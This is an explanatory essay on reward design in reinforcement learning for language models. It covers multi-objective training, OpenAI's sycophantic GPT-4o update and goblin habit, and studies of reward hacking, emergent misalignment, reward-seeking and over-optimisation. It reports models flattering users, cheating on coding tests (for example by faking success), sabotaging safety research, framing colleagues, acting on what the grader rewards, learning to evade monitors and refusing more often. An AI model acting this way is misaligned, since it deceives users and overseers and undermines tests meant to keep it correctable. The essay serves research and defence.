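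In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups, a method that needs fewer training runs. Developers train only one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and take a weighted average of their parameters. For a balance of 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, each parameter is 0.7 times its value in the helpful model plus 0.3 times its value in the harmless one. But a network's behaviour doesn't generally change in proportion to its parameters, and nobody has trained the averaged model for the balance it is meant to provide. A later version, Bone Soups, trains the models to be averaged on mixtures of the rewards, such as 70:30, so that each has already learned something about both goals.

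Developers can also train one model to follow reward weights given in its prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each question and used the same weights to calculate the reward. Asked which animals people can hunt for fun, their model gave a list when the weight was entirely on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws at 50:50, and refused to answer when the weight was entirely on harmlessness.

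Such a model has to be trained with many weightings of the rewards, and the best ones to train on depend on the goals. Concentrating training on balanced weightings worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with only a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers' method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weightings on which the model currently receives the least reward.

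On one pair of goals, MAESTRO took about 9 GPU-hours to train, compared with 18.5 for rewarded soups and 102 for eleven separate models. It generally offered better trade-offs than rewarded soups and matched or beat the separate models, although Bone Soups did about as well on humour and helpfulness. The separate models had probably not reached their best, because a shared model shouldn't be able to beat a model fully trained for a single weighting at that weighting. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when the researchers scored the answers with reward models not used in training.

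The tests used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and at most three goals. Because MAESTRO trains on a weighted sum, it can miss compromises on non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Users who can edit the weights in the prompt can also set the harmlessness weight to zero, so a developer who wants a minimum level of safety has to control that weight or impose a constraint, as in Safe RLHF.

### Small portfolios of models

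A company may not need a different model for every weighting of the rewards, because a model trained for one weighting is often nearly as good for others. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) use this in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* to choose a small set of models in which at least one comes close to the best achievable reward for any given weighting.

The PALM algorithm saves training runs by working out how much a new model could add. Suppose model A, trained only for helpfulness, scores 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety, while model B, trained only for safety, scores 0.60 and 0.95. If each is the best possible at its own goal, no model can average more than (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925 when the goals count equally. Model A averages 0.80, which is 86% of that limit, so a company willing to accept a 15% shortfall doesn't need to train a third model for equal weights.

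PALM repeats this check over a grid of weightings, trains a model only where the existing ones might fall short, and then removes redundant models. In a test with four rewards, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but the algorithm trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. The reduction was much smaller with two rewards, where it trained 6 to 13 models for a grid of 13 weightings. When the researchers tested the four-reward portfolios on all 19 rewards in the dataset, performance fell only moderately, probably because many of the rewards were closely related.

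For the same number of final models, PALM's portfolios usually covered the weightings better than portfolios with evenly spaced or random weights. In one example, the evenly spaced portfolio used weights of 100:0, 50:50 and 0:100, but the 50:50 model's answer was almost identical to the 0:100 model's. PALM chose roughly 70:30 for its third model, whose answer differed from both extremes. The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because it tries more models than it keeps and the simpler methods do not.

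PALM's guarantee covers only the rewards, so a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the model trained with 75:25 weights. With three to six models to choose from, users can compare answers instead of guessing which weights will produce the behaviour they want.

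## How one reward signal changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers choose which prompts a reward applies to, but its effects can reach other prompts. The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so training that strengthens a habit in one setting can strengthen it in others. OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward in ChatGPT's training apparently changed more than its designers intended. Researchers have also produced such effects on purpose. In some experiments, rewarding a model for cheating on coding tasks led to other misbehaviour. In another, rewarding good behaviour in conversations about health reduced cheating on coding tasks.

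### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and fresher training data. Another change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

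User ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A new reward can have this effect even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the primary reward alone, training favours the frank answer. If the ratings are added with a weight above 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total. If training also normalises the total, as GRPO does, the extra variation from the ratings further reduces the primary reward's influence.

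OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly repeated the training reward and could not easily reveal that reward's faults. None of the checks specifically tracked flattery, although staff had discussed the risk of flattery and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

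Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the good test results over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems of personality or honesty block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

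The report establishes that the update included the new reward and made the model more flattering, and that the tests missed the problem. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says that changes which looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem in combination. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company was less cautious and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. How much the ratings contributed is an inference, because neither account reports a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward.

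### The goblins

The second case was harmless, which may be why it lasted longer. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to its source after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly in "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. The personality's instructions to use language playfully explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

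OpenAI therefore audited the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. Comparing answers within a task matters because a request for a fantasy story calls for goblins anyway, and might earn unusually high or low scores for other reasons. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers containing those words.

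Training applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had doubled from 80 to 160 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, they would have risen from about 1 to 2 per 1,000 other answers, so most users would still have seen few.

Reusing the model's answers as training examples may have spread the habit further. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an earlier one. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on such examples can pick up the habit without the original reward, and its own answers may then be used to train the next model.

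OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to limit these mentions.

This evidence is stronger than in the GPT-4o case because the audit links a particular reward to a particular habit, but it still leaves some doubt about the cause. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training because the two rates rose together, but that would also happen if another part of training had raised both. Finding goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5 shows that the loop could operate, but not how many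 goblins it added.

### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

An experiment that changes only the reward can show whether it affects behaviour elsewhere. In an influential experiment published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through extra training documents. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

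MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped leading to wider misbehaviour. The reward was the same with or without that instruction, so the spread must have depended partly on how the prompt presented the cheating.

Other researchers can't rerun the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and coding tasks are private. The UK AI Security Institute produced the first reproduction with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on competition programming problems with three built-in loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to do so anyway in most settings. When the models knew of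 the loopholes only from training documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two gpt-oss models did not.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. These are the results for the Olmo models that learned from documents:

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
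| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from one scenario, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing evidence against a human colleague. Even in that scenario, the misbehaviour rate varied between two runs of the same model, from 65% to 39%. Cheating was also not the only cause, because exposure to the documents raised the average for Olmo 32B and the larger gpt-oss model before any reinforcement learning.

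In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct code would fail, and trained the model five times in each condition. The model became more misaligned in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had not learned to cheat, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it in their models.

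Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers came to support this view, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A team that had only asked the model for its opinions would have expected less misalignment.

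The main counterexample is *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wider range of coding tasks and left the models to find the loopholes themselves. The models found many, such as replacing the program that runs the computer's commands with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating spread to some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess environment, but scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed at about zero, apart from one test that the original Kimi model already sometimes failed.

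Both models do become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to associate it with malice, an association their models had no chance to learn. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too focused on software. Together, these studies give good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating leads it to cheat on similar tasks. Whether it also leads to sabotage or deceit seems to vary with the model and the training, and the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

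### Models that work for the grader

A model rewarded for cheating might instead learn to find out what the grader rewards and do that, which falls between learning a list of tricks and becoming generally malicious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can learn to skip difficult tests without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model will behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

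Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's reward and a model that tries to do what the developers want act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In one of the study's examples of a conflict, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a conflict as a test, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs instead of its prompt.

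They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The measure is

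grader gap = broken promises if the grader wants completion − broken promises if the grader wants honesty

A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers applied the method to checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
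|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. The gap also widened on a second task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. The model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on neutral coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across four checkpoints and 14 kinds of task. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later model had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

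Training on hackable tasks strengthened the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of Yudelson and Ivanov's two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the particular cheats these models used, which suggests that the models had learned more than those cheats.

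The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also have unintended effects on a model. To check the method, the researchers built models with a known loyalty. The method usually identified that loyalty correctly, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four kinds of task.

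In a related finding, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of its own model Claude Opus 4.8 and detected unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The study's companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model could have this awareness without acting on it. If a model does act on it, a good score on a safety test may mean only that the model worked out what the test rewards.

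### Rewarding good behaviour

The effects of a good reward might also spread, as those of a bad one can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated conversations in 12 fields to test for them. A conversation might involve safely withdrawing a patient's medication or making a risky update to a machine's software. Each came with criteria for a good response, and the reward depended on how well the model met them.

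The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

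Some of those tests resemble the training conversations, so the researchers also trained a model whose 5% covered only health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health, including these (higher is better):

| Test | Ordinary training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
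| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The first difference is large, but the model still cheated on many of the impossible tasks. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone did not explain the gains. Neither of OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT includes a comparison like this.

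The new model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, where it usually isn't. Refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when compared only on questions that both models had answered. The average gain on the 16 tests built from real ChatGPT traffic was 3.6 points, which is well below the overall figure but probably a better guide to what users would notice.

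Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by teaching the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

Training a model to behave well gives less protection when later training rewards bad behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on hackable coding tasks in environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's work. The coding training raised the original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems from 3% to 38%, and the models trained to follow the constitution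 learned to cheat as well. Continuing to reward those models for following the constitution during the coding training did not reduce the cheating.

The earlier training had some lasting effect. After the same coding training, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding problems, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. But automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the coding problems.

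## Testing and revising an objective

The circling bicycle and the goblins were discovered only after training. Designers can catch some faults earlier and with less effort by applying an objective to made-up outcomes.

### Ranking outcomes by hand

The simplest check is to write down a few possible outcomes, rank them from best to worst, and see whether the objective's scores give the same order. For mathematics, the outcomes might include a correct proof, a right answer with faulty reasoning, a wrong answer and a reply with no mathematics in it. This check would have quickly exposed the flaw in the reward model that gave Tiwari and colleagues' language model full marks for promising to solve the problem step by step.

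Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied the check to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation.

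The two rewards that passed could still be far too lenient, so Knox and colleagues also asked how many successful trips would make up for one crash. If staying parked scores less than a successful trip and more than a crash, the break-even point is

successful trips per crash = (parked score − crash score) / (success score − parked score)

Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip, so a successful trip scores 100, and a parked car scores 0. A crash halfway scores 50 minus a penalty:

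| Crash penalty | Score for the crash | Successful trips that offset one crash | Distance per crash at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | None needed | None |
| 200 | −150 | 1.5 | 20 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,950 | About 10,000 | 100,000 km |

With a reward of 10 points per kilometre and a penalty of 200 per crash, a car that crashes every 30 km scores better than one that stays parked, even though the penalty looks severe and passes the first check. Nobody can judge the weight on its own, so the calculation converts it into a crash rate that people can compare with that of real drivers.

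None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

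With a realistic penalty, an untrained policy may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

They also check for rewards that score driving habits instead of results, which they found in 13 of the 19 papers. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designers should also look for missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort, and for outcomes counted twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count the same damage twice.

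### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) investigated how this practice affects the reward.

One study used a small game in which a simulated animal lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry. A designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

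The researchers trained a simple learning algorithm with 5,196 different sets of rewards and ranked the sets by the true score they produced, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the rankings was 0.07 after changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 after changing the learning rate. Comparing four different algorithms on 107 sets of rewards gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Over 30 fresh runs, one set averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger under the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 under A2C. Chance differences between similar rewards probably lowered the correlations, since each ranking used only ten runs per set, but they can't explain the large gap between DDQN and A2C.

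Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Over half (53%) submitted rewards whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant chose these:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
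| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

Under these rewards, the best policy is never to eat, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. An animal that stands at the water and drinks forever collects 0.3 at almost every step, while walking to the food risks thirst and a reward of −1. Most participants (83%) set rewards by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Hand-ranked examples therefore need to be whole attempts, scored by their total reward.

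Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, although some of the 15 may have just chosen badly. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task score, which gave one point for each step without hunger, but 97% of participants added something to it. A team can avoid some of these problems by trying the plain score first and by comparing its candidate rewards again whenever it changes the algorithm.

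### When the proxy rises and the outcome gets worse

Some faults appear only under heavy optimisation. One is over-optimisation, where further training keeps raising the proxy while the outcome it stands for gets worse. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) shows that a reward model can be accurate on its test data and still produce a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards answers that were rare in that data. A low enough test error does guarantee a good result, but a team can't assume that its own error is low enough.

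Measuring over-optimisation takes many independent judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models to score well on the smaller models, and tracked the large model's "gold" score.

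One of their methods was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They measured drift from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is √(log n − (n − 1)/n). The gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α describes the early gains and β how quickly they reverse. The score peaks at d = α / 2β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it changes as follows:

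| Answers to choose from | Drift, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The small reward model's score rises throughout the table, so it doesn't show the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve with log d in place of the last d.

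Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with five times as many parameters gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same drift.

Over-optimisation can occur in methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length, which such models easily exploit, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

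Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

This is because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, so choosing well can do no better than finding the best of them. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the KL divergence and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

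Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak scores. But for the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They selected among existing answers or reweighted them rather than training a language model. As in Gao and colleagues' work, a model, not people, judged the answers.

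### Stopping early and keeping a measure out of training

These curves are a reason to save copies of the model throughout training and release the one that scores best on a measure outside the reward. The peak is visible only once the score has started to fall, so training has to run a little past it. A KL penalty does not replace this check. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early, and for a given amount of drift it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

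The outside measure must not share the reward's faults, but OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update did. A measure also stops being independent if a team uses it to choose among hundreds of saved models, because part of the winner's score will be due to luck. Judgements that weren't used in the choice, such as a fresh set of human ratings, give a less biased final score.

When developers add a useful measure to the reward, the model can learn to evade it. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this with a monitor that detected some cheating but made systematic mistakes. When the reward penalised flagged answers, models learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. Cloud's alternative confines what the model learns from flagged answers to an extra set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In models of up to 8 billion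 parameters, this reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended task.

Using several reward models can also help, if they make different mistakes. Suppose three of them score two answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Exploits a flaw in models 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

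The average slightly favours the bad answer, while the lowest score clearly favours the sound one. If all three models had the same flaw, neither rule would help. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that such groups of models reduce over-optimisation. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' 2023 paper says that these groups "do not eliminate" reward hacking.

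### Finding which term is responsible

When a measure shows that something has gone wrong, designers need to know which part of the objective to change. The usual method is to remove one term, retrain and compare. This can mislead when terms overlap or depend on each other. Suppose a model scores 60 without either of two reward terms and 80 with both:

| Case | Only term A | Only term B | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
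|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either term is enough | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

In the top row, both terms look useless when removed one at a time, but removing both loses 20 points. In the bottom row, the drops from removing each term separately add up to 40 points, twice the real gain. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each term's contribution over every order in which the terms could be added. They give each term 10 points in both rows, so designers also need a figure for the interaction to tell the rows apart (−20 in the top row and +20 in the bottom one).

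Testing every combination soon takes too much compute, because ten terms would require 1,024 training runs. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) avoids retraining by testing combinations of the trained model's jobs instead of combinations of reward terms. A search agent reasons, decides whether to search, writes queries and extracts an answer. Selvendran assigned each of these four jobs to either the trained model or its untrained version, and tested all 16 combinations. Training had raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In smaller base models, much of the gain came from reasoning and search decisions improving together, which testing one job at a time could misattribute. The method does not show which reward produced the improvement in each skill.

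Removal tests have another weakness when they compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues point out that a team may have tuned its reward while the algorithm included a certain component. Removing that component may then lower performance only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

Designers can get some information from a single run by tracking each reward term separately. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network to predict future reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, splits that prediction by reward term. If a car does not move, the separate predictions can show whether the predicted reward for progress is too small or the predicted penalty for collisions is too large.

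In its goblin audit, OpenAI asked a related question: which reward favoured a particular habit? *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for such questions. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

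A simplified calculation, which is not Apollo Research's own formula, shows how pressures can add up. Suppose 20% of answers mention goblins, and the reward has two terms:

| Reward term | Average with goblins | Average without | Effect on the share of goblin answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.8 points |
| Playfulness | 0.37 | 0.12 | +4.0 points |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.55 | +3.2 points |

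If one update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + (its reward − the average reward), the share of goblin answers rises from 20% to 23.2%. Each reward term contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × the difference between its average for goblin answers and its average for other answers, so the contributions add up exactly to the 3.2-point rise. Like the audit, the calculation can't separate goblins from the playfulness that comes with them. It also ignores how training on one answer changes a network's other answers.

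Apollo Research reports testing its framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The work is too new for other groups to have tested it, and findings about training don't always carry over to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but the result weakens the case that reward-seeking is a general result of such training.

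### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eureka gave GPT-4 the code for a simulated robot task and asked for several reward functions. It trained a robot with each, kept the one with the best task score, then showed GPT-4 the results and asked for better versions. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

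GPT-4 wrote the rewards, but people wrote the task scores used to select among them. If a task score counts only the distance a robot covers, the search may select a reward that makes the robot throw itself forward and fall. Automatic search also repeats the practice that Booth and colleagues criticised, faster and on a larger scale. They note that such methods usually settle on a reward and then tune the rest of the system around it, and they suggest searching for both together.

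Luck also becomes a bigger problem. Suppose a search tries 80 equally good rewards, and chance moves each measured score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The winner will look about 12 points better than the average. Retraining with the winning reward from new random starting points would remove this false advantage.

More recent systems often use a language model as the judge, so that no task score has to be written by hand. This makes the judge itself the thing to check. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They had to revise the reward twice:

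- **A score for how concerning the findings were.** The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings.
- **A pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour.** The auditor learned to announce conclusions it had not established.
- **A comparison of two investigations of the same planted behaviour.** A judge chose the better one. This held up better, but the auditor also needed practice on models with nothing planted, or it raised too many false alarms.

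When half of its training was on harmless models, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target realism separately. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the judge may have scored realistic investigations higher anyway. The auditor also did well on harder models whose hidden behaviour came from training instead of instructions.

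Planted behaviours let Rosu and Wang check the judge against known answers, just as Hu and colleagues could check their progress score against data they had damaged themselves. Known answers are much better evidence than another model's opinion, because judges can disagree widely, as they did about the rubric-trained medical model. But planted faults cover only the kinds someone thought to plant, so people still have to read a sample of the highest-scoring results and decide whether they would have ranked them first.
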